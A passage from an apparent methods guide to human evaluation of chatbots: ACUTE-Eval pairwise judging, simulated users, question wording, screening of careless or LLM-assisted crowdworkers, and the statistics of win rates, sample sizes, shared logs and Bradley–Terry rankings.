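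The PersonaChat results help explain the Hugging Face model's conflicting scores. The ConvAI2 baseline beat the Hugging Face model 77–23. In Li and colleagues' study, the baseline had lost to it 45–55 with human partners but won 74–26 in self-chat. The Hugging Face model therefore had trouble outside self-chat too, and may have needed a human partner to keep the conversation on track. The two studies also asked judges different questions, so the model may have been more pleasant than it was humanlike.

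Spot the Bot has some advantages over comparing self-chats. Both chatbots are in the same conversation, so neither gets a better topic, and the judge reads one short log rather than two whole ones. Deriu and colleagues estimate that a matchup takes 16 minutes of judging, based on 40 annotations of 24 seconds each. This looks too low, because they needed about 40 conversations for a stable ranking, and two judges labelled each of three segments per conversation. Those 240 annotations would take about 96 minutes.

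The larger drawback of this method is that researchers can't reuse stored logs. A new chatbot has to talk to every existing one, so the researchers must be able to run them all, which would have ruled out Meena. The method also favors chatbots that pass for human, so one that openly said it was an AI would lose no matter how enjoyable it was to talk to.

### Simulated users

Researchers now often use a language model to play a human user. Unlike self-chat, this gives every system the same kind of partner, and the researcher can tell that partner to be confused, impatient or sceptical. Much of the recent evidence comes from practical tasks rather than small talk.

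Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent served them all. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators gave more information up front than people did and rarely pushed back. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

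Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. They also wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found, which made the simulator behave more like a person in some ways, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and found that its success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. With real customers, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the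 second. Some of this error may be noise, because the simulated rates came from only five runs per task, but that affects both groups.

Conversations with simulated users also failed in different ways from conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each type and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated users and 24% of those with people, where the user was more often the source of the problem. A developer working only from simulations could focus on fixing the agent's execution and neglect how it handles confused customers.

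Other studies also found both similarities and differences between simulated and real users. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers completed as many tasks as people and took as many turns, but they chose different products and shopped in different ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap from real users. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards narrowing that gap.

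These gaps matter less if the aim is only to rank models, as in ACUTE-Eval. An easy partner doesn't distort the ranking if it is equally easy for every model. Zhou's and Seshadri's teams each concentrated on a single agent, so their results don't settle whether it is. *SimulatorArena* (2025) offers more favourable evidence, from 909 conversations in which people used AI models for maths tutoring or writing documents. When simulators had a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments on both tasks. That is probably enough to tell a strong assistant from a weak one, but not to separate two of similar quality.

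Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to open-ended social conversation. For practical tasks, they recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check that the ranking holds. BlenderBot's developers had worked similarly, using self-chat for the many early choices and human partners for the few remaining models.

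## The judge's task: the screen, the question and the checks on workers

The judge's screen shows the two conversations side by side, with the evaluated speakers in blue and their partners in gray. The judge answers one question by choosing between two statements, such as "I would prefer to talk to Speaker 1" and "I would prefer to talk to Speaker 2", and can add a short written reason.

Li and colleagues strongly encouraged judges to give a reason for each vote but did not require it, as Smith and colleagues later did. The effort of writing a reason may discourage judges from clicking without reading, and the reasons give researchers some idea of what judges noticed. Smith and colleagues analysed the reasons people gave in per-turn choices between versions of BlenderBot. People who preferred the version with a minimum reply length often used words like "detailed" and "longer", while those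 who preferred the version without one wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". When the two versions differed only in size, people gave similar reasons for choosing either one.

The judge can't declare a tie. This stops people from avoiding a hard decision, and it may bring out slight preferences they would otherwise not report. But a 50–50 result could mean either that half the judges strongly preferred each model or that nobody saw any difference.

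A tie button separates these cases, but researchers must then decide how to count the ties. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, the new model won 72% of the comparisons of whole conversations, lost 12% and tied 16%. If the judges had been forced to choose and had split evenly on the ties, it would have won 80–20. Dropping the ties would give 86–14. Win rates from studies that treat ties differently are therefore not directly comparable.

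### Choosing the wording

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers, so Li and colleagues tested 13 questions before their main comparisons. They picked one pair of logs by hand for each chat task. One log showed two people talking, and the other showed a person talking with a weak model that repeated itself a lot, so there was a clear right answer. About 20 judges answered each question, and the researchers recorded the share who chose the more popular speaker. For each quality, they kept the wording that produced the highest share.

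| Quality | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? (chosen) | 87.5% |
| | Which speaker do you think is more captivating? | 84.2% |
| | Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| Interestingness | If one is interesting and one is boring, who is more interesting? (chosen, shortened) | 86.7% |
| | Which speaker is more interesting to talk to? | 81.5% |
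| | Who would you rather talk to for fun? | 70.8% |
| | Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Humanness | Which speaker sounds more human? (chosen) | 76.9% |
| | Which speaker sounds more like a real person? | 76.9% |
| | If one is human and one is a bot, which is human? (shortened) | 71.4% |
| Knowledge | If one is more knowledgeable and one more ignorant, who is more knowledgeable? (chosen, shortened) | 100% |
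| | Which speaker is more knowledgeable? | 88.9% |
| | Which speaker is more well-informed? | 85.0% |

The chosen interestingness question is "If you had to say one of these speakers is interesting and one is ..." The chosen knowledge question also starts with "If you had to say". Two humanness questions tied, and Li and colleagues kept the one with a statistically significant result, which presumably had more votes.

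With 20 votes, one judge changing their vote moves the agreement by 5 percentage points. The three engagingness questions are within 5 points of each other, so a single judge could have changed which one had the highest agreement.

The interestingness questions differ by more, from 69.6% to 86.7%. Li and colleagues cite this 17-point gap as evidence that wording matters, but it amounts to only three or four judges, and chance could explain it. If all four questions had the same true agreement of about 77%, and 20 judges answered each, the highest and lowest results would still typically be about 19 points apart. The lowest figures are also weaker than they look, because the researchers measured agreement as the share of judges who chose the more popular speaker. On that measure, 20 people clicking at random would average about 59%.

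Some of the differences may still be real. People are used to picking the better of two options, so when asked which speaker was more *boring*, a few may have clicked on the one they liked. Phrasing the question as a contrast between two extremes did best for interestingness and knowledge but worst for humanness, so there is no obvious rule for wording the questions.

The chosen wordings are sensible, but there is little evidence that they are better than the others. Their main benefit may be that other researchers can reuse them. Smith and colleagues used three of the four word for word, which makes their results easier to compare with the original ones.

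### What the question measures

Even perfect agreement among judges would not prove that a question measures what it is meant to measure. If judges had to say which speaker wrote more words, nearly all of them would agree, but their answers would be a poor measure of how interesting the speakers were. Li and colleagues say that high agreement makes it more likely that judges understand a question the same way, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee they understand it as the researcher intended.

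The choice of logs makes this harder to check. The weak models repeated themselves, which people dislike, so a judge could pick the human on any of the 13 questions just by noticing the repetition. A question that works well on such an easy pair may also be less useful for comparing two good models with different strengths.

The main results are better evidence, because Li and colleagues asked about both engagingness and knowledge in the Wizard of Wikipedia comparisons. Two of the models there are retrieval models, one with access to Wikipedia passages and one without. Each faced the same opponent, a generative model with access to Wikipedia:

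| Retrieval model | Win rate on engagingness | Win rate on knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| With Wikipedia | 63% | 70% |
| Without Wikipedia | 64% | 54% |

The two models did equally well on engagingness, but the one with Wikipedia did much better on knowledge. This is what should happen if the knowledge question measures knowledge. However, when judges compared the two directly, the one with Wikipedia won only 49% of votes on the knowledge question. The model without it may have seemed knowledgeable because people with access to Wikipedia had written the messages it chose from.

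Smith and colleagues found that per-turn choices differed less between questions. The standard BlenderBot won 63% of choices on preference, 63% on humanness and 68% on interestingness against the version with no minimum reply length. Against a much smaller version, it won 48%, 51% and 49%. They could not tell whether people treated the questions as the same, or whether models that do well on one quality usually do well on the others.

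Smith and colleagues got a clearer separation between the three questions when people chatted with one model and saw all the questions on the same screen. People marked 70% of the standard BlenderBot's replies as engaging and 70% as human-like, but only 44% as interesting. The researchers suggest that seeing the questions together helped people tell them apart. ACUTE-Eval judges see one question at a time, so they have no such reminder that "human" and "interesting" are supposed to mean different things. This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also measure different things. ACUTE-Eval gives a win rate, while the chat method gives a share of approved replies, and a model can be interesting in less than half of its replies and still be more interesting than its rival.

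Researchers can also define the quality they want judges to assess. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *TurnGuide*, for dialogues generated by speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. Their judges heard two recordings, with transcripts, and chose the one with better "semantic quality". The researchers told them this meant that the dialogue was understandable, coherent and informative, and didn't contradict itself. They also told judges to ignore the sound of the voices and any interruptions, unless these made the content hard to follow, and to overlook minor transcript errors.

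Cui and colleagues checked scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by having three judges compare 30 pairs of dialogues. The judges had to choose one dialogue from each pair, and their choices matched the scores for 25 of the pairs.

Detailed instructions like these should reduce disagreement about what the question means, but the researcher then decides what makes a good conversation. For a speech model, an interruption at the wrong moment might matter more to a user than a slightly incoherent sentence. The question about a long conversation lets judges weigh such things for themselves. That question is probably better for finding out what people like, while a question about a defined quality is more useful for finding out whether a particular change to a model worked.

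### A model against itself

Li and colleagues also ran an A/A test, in which both evaluated speakers are the same model, so the votes should split about evenly. They ran it with their chosen questions for engagingness, interestingness and humanness, and all three results were close to 50–50.

An A/A test can reveal a preference for one side of the screen. Suppose that a fraction *b* of judges always pick the speaker on the left, and that the other judges prefer model A with probability *p*. If model A is always on the left, its win rate will be

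(1 − *b*)*p* + *b*

With *b* = 0.1, two equally good models would score 55% and 45%. Showing each model on the left half the time removes this advantage, because the habitual left-clickers then split their votes evenly. Model A's win rate becomes (1 − *b*)*p* + *b*/2, which is 50% when the models are equally good.

Later studies routinely randomise the order. Smith and colleagues randomised the order of the two replies in their per-turn choices, and Cui and colleagues also told judges that the order was random, so that they wouldn't assume either position was better.

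An A/A test can easily miss a small bias. With 100 votes, chance alone will often move the result 5 points from an even split, and in about one test in 20 it will move it 10 or more. Judges who click at random without reading anything will also pass, since their votes split evenly too. Researchers therefore need a comparison with a known answer to check whether judges can recognise a better model.

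### Catching careless judges

Li and colleagues gave every judge a control comparison first. It paired a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak model. They removed all the votes of anyone who preferred the weak model or never gave a reason for their choices.

Someone who clicks at random has a 50% chance of passing one control comparison, so some random votes will remain. Their effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a fraction *f* of the votes are random and the other judges prefer model A with probability *p*. Half of the random votes go to model A, so its win rate will be

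(1 − *f*)*p* + *f*/2

Random votes pull every result towards 50% but don't change which model is ahead. If a fraction *f* of the votes are random, the lead shrinks by that fraction. When *f* is 0.2, a true win rate of 70% appears as 66%, so a lead of 40 points becomes 32.

More control comparisons would catch more random clickers. The figures in the table below hold if a third of the recruits click at random, careful judges always pass, and everyone who passes casts the same number of votes.

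| Control comparisons | Random clickers who pass | Random share of remaining votes | A true 70% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6% | 69% |

The first control helps the most, which fits Li and colleagues' view that using just one gave a reasonable balance between cost and noise. Extra controls take time and remove some careful judges. On the handpicked PersonaChat logs, where the right answer was supposed to be clear, one judge in eight disagreed with the majority about whom they would prefer to talk to. If careful judges fail one control in ten, requiring them to pass three would exclude 27% of them.

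Smith and colleagues used a stricter entrance test for per-turn choices. Workers had to pick the better reply in four pairs and had two attempts to get all four right. Someone guessing has a 1 in 16 chance of passing each attempt, or about 12% over both.

Neither kind of test catches every careless judge. A judge who skims can spot a repetitive model and pass the control, then miss a subtle contradiction in the next pair. Some judges may also use a shortcut, such as always choosing the speaker who writes more. Their votes are not random, so they can favour one model, and the formula above no longer applies.

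Strict screening can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers but still paid all 41, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Reading two conversations is a different task but requires the same kind of attention, so a budget based only on the price per vote could be far too low.

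Li and colleagues also limited how many votes each worker could cast. If ten people cast 16 votes each, the 160 votes reflect only ten people's tastes, and one person with unusual preferences can noticeably affect the result. In early trials, they found this limit important for getting the same result twice. They recommend only a few votes per worker, although their own rule allowed each worker as many votes as there were matchups, which could be a lot in a large study. Smith and colleagues allowed each worker one vote per matchup and question.

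Smith and colleagues followed the earlier study in collecting votes only on weekdays, between about 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. US Eastern time, and used only US residents. This probably makes the pool of judges more consistent from one study to the next, but also less representative of the people who might use a chatbot.

Li and colleagues' last rule is to show each pair of conversations at most once. With 100 logs per model, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs, far more than the number of votes. If there are enough logs, each log also appears only once. This prevents an unusually good or bad conversation from dominating the result, and Li and colleagues found that it made their results more stable across repeated experiments.

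Because no two judges see the same pair, researchers can't tell whether a 60% win rate means that judges would disagree about most pairs, or that they would agree on each pair and model A had the better conversation in 60% of them. To find out, researchers would have to show some pairs to several judges, as Cui and colleagues did.

### Judges who use language models

Careless crowdworkers in 2019 clicked at random or skimmed. They can now paste both conversations into a chatbot and ask which speaker is better and why. The chatbot would almost certainly pass the control comparison and would write a good reason for its choice.

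Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of language model use in a survey about drones and privacy, which 250 people took in July and August 2025. Using clues such as pasted text, they estimated the share of participants who had used a model for at least one written answer. It was under 10% on the platform Prolific but over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even though every participant had an approval rate above 98% for past work. They could not confirm who had used a model, and the figures include people who only wanted help with their writing.

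Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 said they had seen answers written by language models. The most common warning signs were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast work, though neither is proof. Some of the others may have missed such answers, since the most experienced researchers were more likely to report them.

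Neither study tested whether crowdworkers let a language model choose between two conversations. For ACUTE-Eval, this matters more than who wrote the reason. A judge who reads both logs, votes and then asks a chatbot to tidy up the explanation has still given a human opinion. If the chatbot also chooses the speaker, its preferences become part of the result. Suppose that people prefer model A with probability *p*, that the chatbot prefers it with probability *q*, and that a fraction *g* of the votes come from the chatbot. Model A's win rate is then

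(1 − *g*)*p* + *gq*

If people prefer model A 45% of the time, a chatbot picks it 75% of the time, and a fifth of the votes come from the chatbot (*g* = 0.2), model A wins 51% of votes despite being less popular with people. Random votes in the same proportion could not have put it ahead.

Attempts to stop workers from using AI have had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked 50 people not to use AI and found no suspected use, but suspected use there was already low. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, and the answers got worse. They recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI use. Researchers running ACUTE-Eval can also choose their platform carefully or recruit judges they know.

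The written reason may be more useful now than it was in 2019, because it may help researchers tell AI agents from human workers. A vote is a single click, which gives researchers almost nothing to check. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, report that AI agents that complete entire surveys on their own are still thought to be rare on most platforms, and that written answers distinguished these agents from people better than timing or ratings did.

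### Running the task in ParlAI

Researchers don't have to build the screen themselves, because Facebook included ACUTE-Eval in its ParlAI toolkit. Miller, Feng and colleagues (2017, *ParlAI*) connected the toolkit to Mechanical Turk so that researchers could recruit people from within it. A companion program, Mephisto, now handles the crowdsourcing.

To compare two models, a researcher names them in a settings file and chooses a question. The instructions from Smith and colleagues offer three types of question: engaging, human and interesting. According to ParlAI's *Releases*, the developers added the interestingness and knowledge questions after the software's first versions. They also added a record of when each task starts and ends, which can help identify judges who voted too quickly to have read the conversations.

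The software launches tasks in a test version of Mechanical Turk by default, so researchers can try the screen without paying anyone. It can cap the number of tasks per worker, and it warns researchers when their ACUTE-Eval settings differ from the recommended ones. Before starting, researchers should check the settings that control whether it randomises pairs and conversations.

For short tasks, Urbanek and colleagues recommend testing workers at the start and giving those who fail a "soft block", which keeps them out of that task but lets them do other work for the same researcher. They advise against refusing payment except in clear cases. If many workers make the same mistake, the instructions are probably unclear, and the researcher should rewrite them.

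Changing the screen itself takes more work. *LEGOEval* (2021), which introduced a competing toolkit, credits ParlAI with ready-made templates but not with a flexible interface, so a researcher who wants to add a tie button or put several questions on one screen may have to edit ParlAI's code.

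## From votes to a verdict: win rates, tests and sample sizes

If a system receives *x* of the *n* votes in a matchup, its win rate is *x*/*n*. Two equally good systems will rarely split the votes exactly in half, so a win rate above 50% is not enough to show that one is better.

### Testing a win rate

Li and colleagues suggest a binomial test, which treats every vote as the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that *n* tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the actual one. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Smith and colleagues use the two-sided version, which counts uneven splits in either direction, because they can't be sure in advance which system will win.

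The self-chat comparisons of BlenderBot versions had about 140 votes each. With 140 coin tosses, each side gets 70 on average, with a standard deviation of

√(140 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.9

A split at least as uneven as 82 to 58 would occur by chance about 5.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 83 to 57 about 3.5%. A system therefore needs 83 of the 140 votes (59%) for a significant result at the 5% level.

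The win rate needed for statistical significance depends on the number of votes, so a significant difference can be small. With 10,000 votes, a win rate of 51% would be enough.

Researchers also have to decide on the number of votes before they start. If they check the result five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, they will find a "winner" between two equal systems about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Modern software makes it easy to stop early like this by accident. *PANEL* (2026) presents an open-source platform for human evaluations where win rates update as people submit their answers.

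### How many votes a matchup needs

Requiring a low p-value limits the risk of declaring a winner when there is none. But with too few votes, a test can miss a real difference. A test's power is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for testing any proportion. For a two-sided test against 50% at the 5% level, with 80% power, it becomes

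*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where *p* is the true win rate, the one the system would get from an unlimited number of votes. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,560 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 75% | 29 | 38 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of votes needed. An optional correction for votes being whole numbers has a much smaller effect, adding 20 votes at a 55% win rate, 10 at 60% and 4 at 75%.

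With 140 votes, a system with a true win rate of 60% has only a 60% chance of a significant result. At 55%, the chance is about 18%. If the 55% system does get a significant result, its measured win rate will be at least 59%, because nothing lower would have been significant. Small studies that report only their significant results will therefore tend to exaggerate small differences.

Smith and colleagues collected more votes than this. After they removed unsuitable workers, each of their ACUTE-Eval matchups had at least 191 votes per question, and the average was 324. With 324 votes, a test has 80% power to detect a true win rate of about 58%.

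Before running a study, nobody knows the true win rate. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and a simpler formula for 90% power:

*n* ≈ 2.63 / (*p* − 0.5)²

In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full study needs about 731 votes. That estimate is imprecise because the pilot result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. By the same formula, the study would need 66 votes if the true rate is 70% and more than 26,000 if it is 51%. A pilot can show that one system is far ahead, but it can't distinguish a small lead from none. Lee likewise recommends pilots for screening rather than for picking a winner.

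Lee also checked how often real comparisons are this close, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Among 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 votes, not counting ties, six had win rates within 10 points of 50%. A typical pair among those six would need about 500 votes for 90% power. The median pair among all 34 split about 82% to 18% and would need only 26. Lee thinks the median split is this wide partly because lopsided pairs attracted more votes and so were more likely to be included. Developers choosing between two versions of their own model will probably face close matchups more often than this sample suggests.

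Making the conversations more alike may reduce the number of votes needed. Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts, and found that for the same pairs of models, win rates had about a third less variance between prompts in MT-Bench. For ACUTE-Eval, the equivalent would be to give everyone the same topic, though the result would then apply only to that topic. The benefit is also uncertain, since the closest pairs in MT-Bench were even closer than those in Arena.

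### When the votes split almost evenly

Suppose a system wins 49% of 140 votes, the win rate that BlenderBot's best version achieved against human speakers. The result is nowhere near significant, and it is tempting to conclude that the two are equally good. A confidence interval shows why this would be a mistake. An approximate 95% interval is

0.49 ± 1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 140) = 0.49 ± 0.083

The true win rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 41%, where judges clearly prefer the opponent, to 57%, where they prefer the system. The votes rule out a large difference in either direction, but not a moderate one.

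Before claiming that two systems are about equal, researchers should decide how large a difference they are willing to ignore. If they choose 5 points, the whole interval has to lie between 45% and 55%. That takes at least 385 votes if the votes split exactly in half, and more if they don't. Lee recommends reporting win rates together with the smallest difference the study could reliably have detected. With 140 votes and 80% power, that difference corresponds to a true win rate of about 62%.

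### Votes that share a conversation

All these calculations assume that the votes are independent, meaning that if we already know the overall win rate, knowing one vote doesn't help us predict another. This assumption fails when researchers show the same log more than once. If a model contradicts itself badly in one log, it will probably lose most of the comparisons that include that log.

With *N* logs per model, there are *N*² possible pairs, so 20 logs per model would allow 400 votes without repeating a pair. Smith and colleagues rely on this when they estimate how many hours of work ACUTE-Eval needs. They warn that judges may then see only a handful of conversations, which may not represent the models' true performance. In this example, all 400 votes would be based on only 20 conversations per model.

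The statistics for this problem come from data such as film ratings, where each person rates many films and each film has many ratings. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, treats each rating as an overall average, plus an effect of the person, plus an effect of the film, plus a remainder. For ACUTE-Eval, the two effects are those of model A's log and model B's log. Their variances are *a* and *b*, and *e* is the variance of the remainder, which includes differences in the judges' tastes. If researchers use all the logs equally often, the variance of the win rate over *n* votes is approximately

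Var = *a*/*N* + *b*/*N* + *e*/*n*

More votes shrink only the last term. The first two depend on the number of logs, so extra votes eventually make almost no difference.

As an invented example, take *a* = *b* = 0.03 and *e* = 0.19. These add up to 0.25, the variance of a single vote when the systems are evenly matched. With 20 logs per model and 400 votes,

Var = 0.03/20 + 0.03/20 + 0.19/400 ≈ 0.0035

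so the standard error, which is the square root, is about 0.059. The simple binomial test uses 0.25/400 for the variance and gets a standard error of 0.025. The real margin of error is more than twice as wide, and the 400 votes are worth about 72 independent ones. If the two models are equally good, the simple test will still declare one of them better about 40% of the time, instead of 5%.

| Logs per model | Votes | Standard error in the simple test | Standard error allowing for shared logs |
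|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 (each log once) | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.059 |
| 100 | 140 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 400 (each log once) | 0.025 | 0.025 |

When each log appears only once, *n* equals *N* and the two calculations agree. This is another reason for Li and colleagues' rule that judges should see each log once if there are enough logs. Reusing logs still helps, since going from 20 votes to 400 on the same logs nearly halves the standard error, but it is a mistake to analyse the votes as if they came from 400 separate conversations. With 100 logs per model and about 140 votes, the problem is minor, at least with these invented variances.

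Researchers can't estimate *a* and *b* from a study that shows each log only once, because they can't separate the log's effect from the judge's taste. Both values could be much larger than 0.03 for a model that is usually good but occasionally fails badly. Gao and Owen (2016) describe an extreme case in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*. Netflix's published data contained about 100 million ratings but only about 18,000 films. For a statistic that depends mostly on the film, those ratings may provide only as much information as about 18,000 independent ones, and even less because some films appear far more often than others. ACUTE-Eval researchers can avoid this imbalance by using each log equally often.

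Lee tested for a similar effect in Chatbot Arena, where votes on the same prompt might be related, and found almost none. But people there rarely repeated a prompt, so the result doesn't rule out the effect in a study that collects hundreds of votes on a small set of conversation logs.

Judges who vote several times in a matchup cause the same problem, and another term in the formula would account for them.

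Researchers who have already reused their logs heavily can estimate the margin of error by resampling. The usual bootstrap repeatedly draws votes at random, with repeats, and measures how much the win rate varies. This treats the votes as independent, and *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that it can severely underestimate the variance. Owen's version draws logs instead of votes. Researchers draw *N* of model A's logs, with repeats, do the same for model B, and keep the votes on whichever pairs of drawn logs the judges compared. The spread of the resulting win rates then reflects the chance variation in which conversations were collected.

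Owen's method tends to overestimate the variance. The error is small when each log appears in many votes and log quality matters a lot, but the estimate is about three times too high when each log appears only once. The binomial test is a better choice in that case.

### Testing many matchups at once

The 2019 study applied the 5% threshold to each of its 28 PersonaChat matchups. If none of the systems differed, an average of 28 × 0.05 = 1.4 matchups would still produce significant results by chance. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%.

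The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 28 tests, each p-value must be below about 0.0018. With 140 votes, a system would need about 89 wins instead of 83.

Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. Researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/28, the next with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first one above its threshold. All the results before that one are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, allowing some false positives but keeping their expected share of the significant results below a chosen level, such as 5%. It suits a developer looking for promising changes to test again, while Holm's method is better for a paper that will announce winners.

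*evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that compares language models and offers both corrections. It applies them to every pair of models, including pairs that a researcher might prefer not to report. This matters because correcting for five reported matchups is not enough if the researcher ran 28 and picked the best five. The same problem arises when a researcher asks several questions about each matchup and reports only the one that gave a significant result.

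### The 2019 ranking

Li and colleagues ranked the systems from their 28 matchups. The table shows how often each row's system beat each column's system on the long-conversation question, using logs of human-model conversations.

| | Polyencoder | Lost in Conversation | Interesting | Hugging Face | Inquisitive | ConvAI2 baseline | Repetition-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 53% | 65% | 52% | 64% | 71% | 60% | 67% |
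| Polyencoder | | 53% | 54% | 57% | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Lost in Conversation | | | 52% | 54% | 52% | 57% | 68% |
| Interesting | | | | 55% | 59% | 57% | 66% |
| Hugging Face | | | | | 51% | 55% | 54% |
| Inquisitive | | | | | | 57% | 58% |
| ConvAI2 baseline | | | | | | | 50% |

No system lost to one below it, though the last two tied. Li and colleagues describe this as a clean order with no "rock-paper-scissors effects", where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

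A cycle-free result is good evidence that the votes reflect real differences. If every matchup had been a coin toss, an order this consistent would have come up less than once in 3,000 attempts. But it is much weaker evidence about systems next to each other in the ranking. Their win rates against each other range from 50% to 57%, and none of these would be significant with 140 votes. Confirming Lost in Conversation's 52% win rate against the Interesting model would take about 4,900 votes.

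There is also some evidence that the Interesting model should rank above Lost in Conversation. Averaged over all seven opponents, the Interesting model won 54% of votes and Lost in Conversation 52%, mainly because the Interesting model did much better against humans. The Interesting model also won their direct matchup on the other two questions Li and colleagues asked, by 54% to 46% on sounding human and by 57% to 43% on interestingness. The safest reading is that humans and the Polyencoder are near the top of the table, the baseline and the Repetition-controlled model are near the bottom, and the order in the middle is uncertain.

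### Scores from incomplete matchups

Testing every pair quickly becomes expensive. With 24 systems, there are 276 pairs. The usual way to rank systems without running every matchup is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to work by Zermelo in 1929. It gives each system a single positive number, its strength, and assumes that the probability of system *i* beating system *j* is

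*s<sub>i</sub>* / (*s<sub>i</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>*)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a system with strength 3 should beat one with strength 2 in 60% of votes. Software finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so researchers can set one system's strength to 1 and measure the others against it. *PANEL* reports Bradley–Terry scores along with win rates.

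The model can predict a matchup that nobody has run, because the odds multiply. In the 2019 table, humans beat the Polyencoder by 53 to 47 and the Polyencoder beat the Repetition-controlled model by 69 to 31. The predicted odds for humans against the Repetition-controlled model are

(53/47) × (69/31) ≈ 2.5

or a win rate of about 72%. The actual figure was 67%, which is fairly close. Other predictions are worse. Going through Lost in Conversation, humans should have beaten the Interesting model 67% of the time, but they managed only 52%. A proper fit uses all the votes at once, which makes it less sensitive to one odd matchup.

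Seven matchups are enough to rank eight systems if every system is connected to every other through a chain of opponents. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking is impossible without such connections. A new chatbot could therefore join a ranking of eight systems after one matchup instead of eight. But errors build up along the chain. If seven close matchups connect eight systems in a line, the estimated difference between the two ends has about seven times the variance of a direct comparison with as many votes as each matchup. A few extra matchups between distant systems would reduce this variance a lot.

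The analysis usually assumes that the choice of matchups doesn't depend on how good the systems are. Developers may break this assumption if they test a new model only against opponents they expect it to beat, or leave out a matchup after seeing the result.

Cycles are a more basic problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least the larger of those two margins. If judges preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60% to 40%, the model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% win rate in each pairing. For example, judges might prefer a funny chatbot to a knowledgeable one, the knowledgeable one to a sympathetic one, and the sympathetic one to the funny one. Eight systems have 28 pairwise win rates, but the model has only seven free parameters, so it can't reproduce every possible pattern of win rates.

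A cycle in the results can arise by chance. If three systems are equally good and each matchup is a coin toss, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Researchers should therefore be cautious about interpreting a cycle among close systems. Cycles also occur when language models are the judges, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found them more often among items of similar quality.

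Researchers who don't trust the model's assumption can rank systems by their average win rates instead. This method is simple and still works when there are cycles, but it ignores indirect comparisons, so a system that faced only weak opponents will rank too high.

A study that aims for a ranking also needs a different sample-size calculation, because it doesn't need a conclusive result for every pair. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated votes on 24 systems and counted how often they recovered the right ranking. It reached its 90% target with 80 listeners making 30 comparisons each, or 2,400 votes, whereas 194 votes on each of the 276 pairs would have required more than 53,000. This estimate is only as good as the simulation's assumptions about how far apart the systems are, and a field with many near-ties would need more votes.

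### Which conversations are informative

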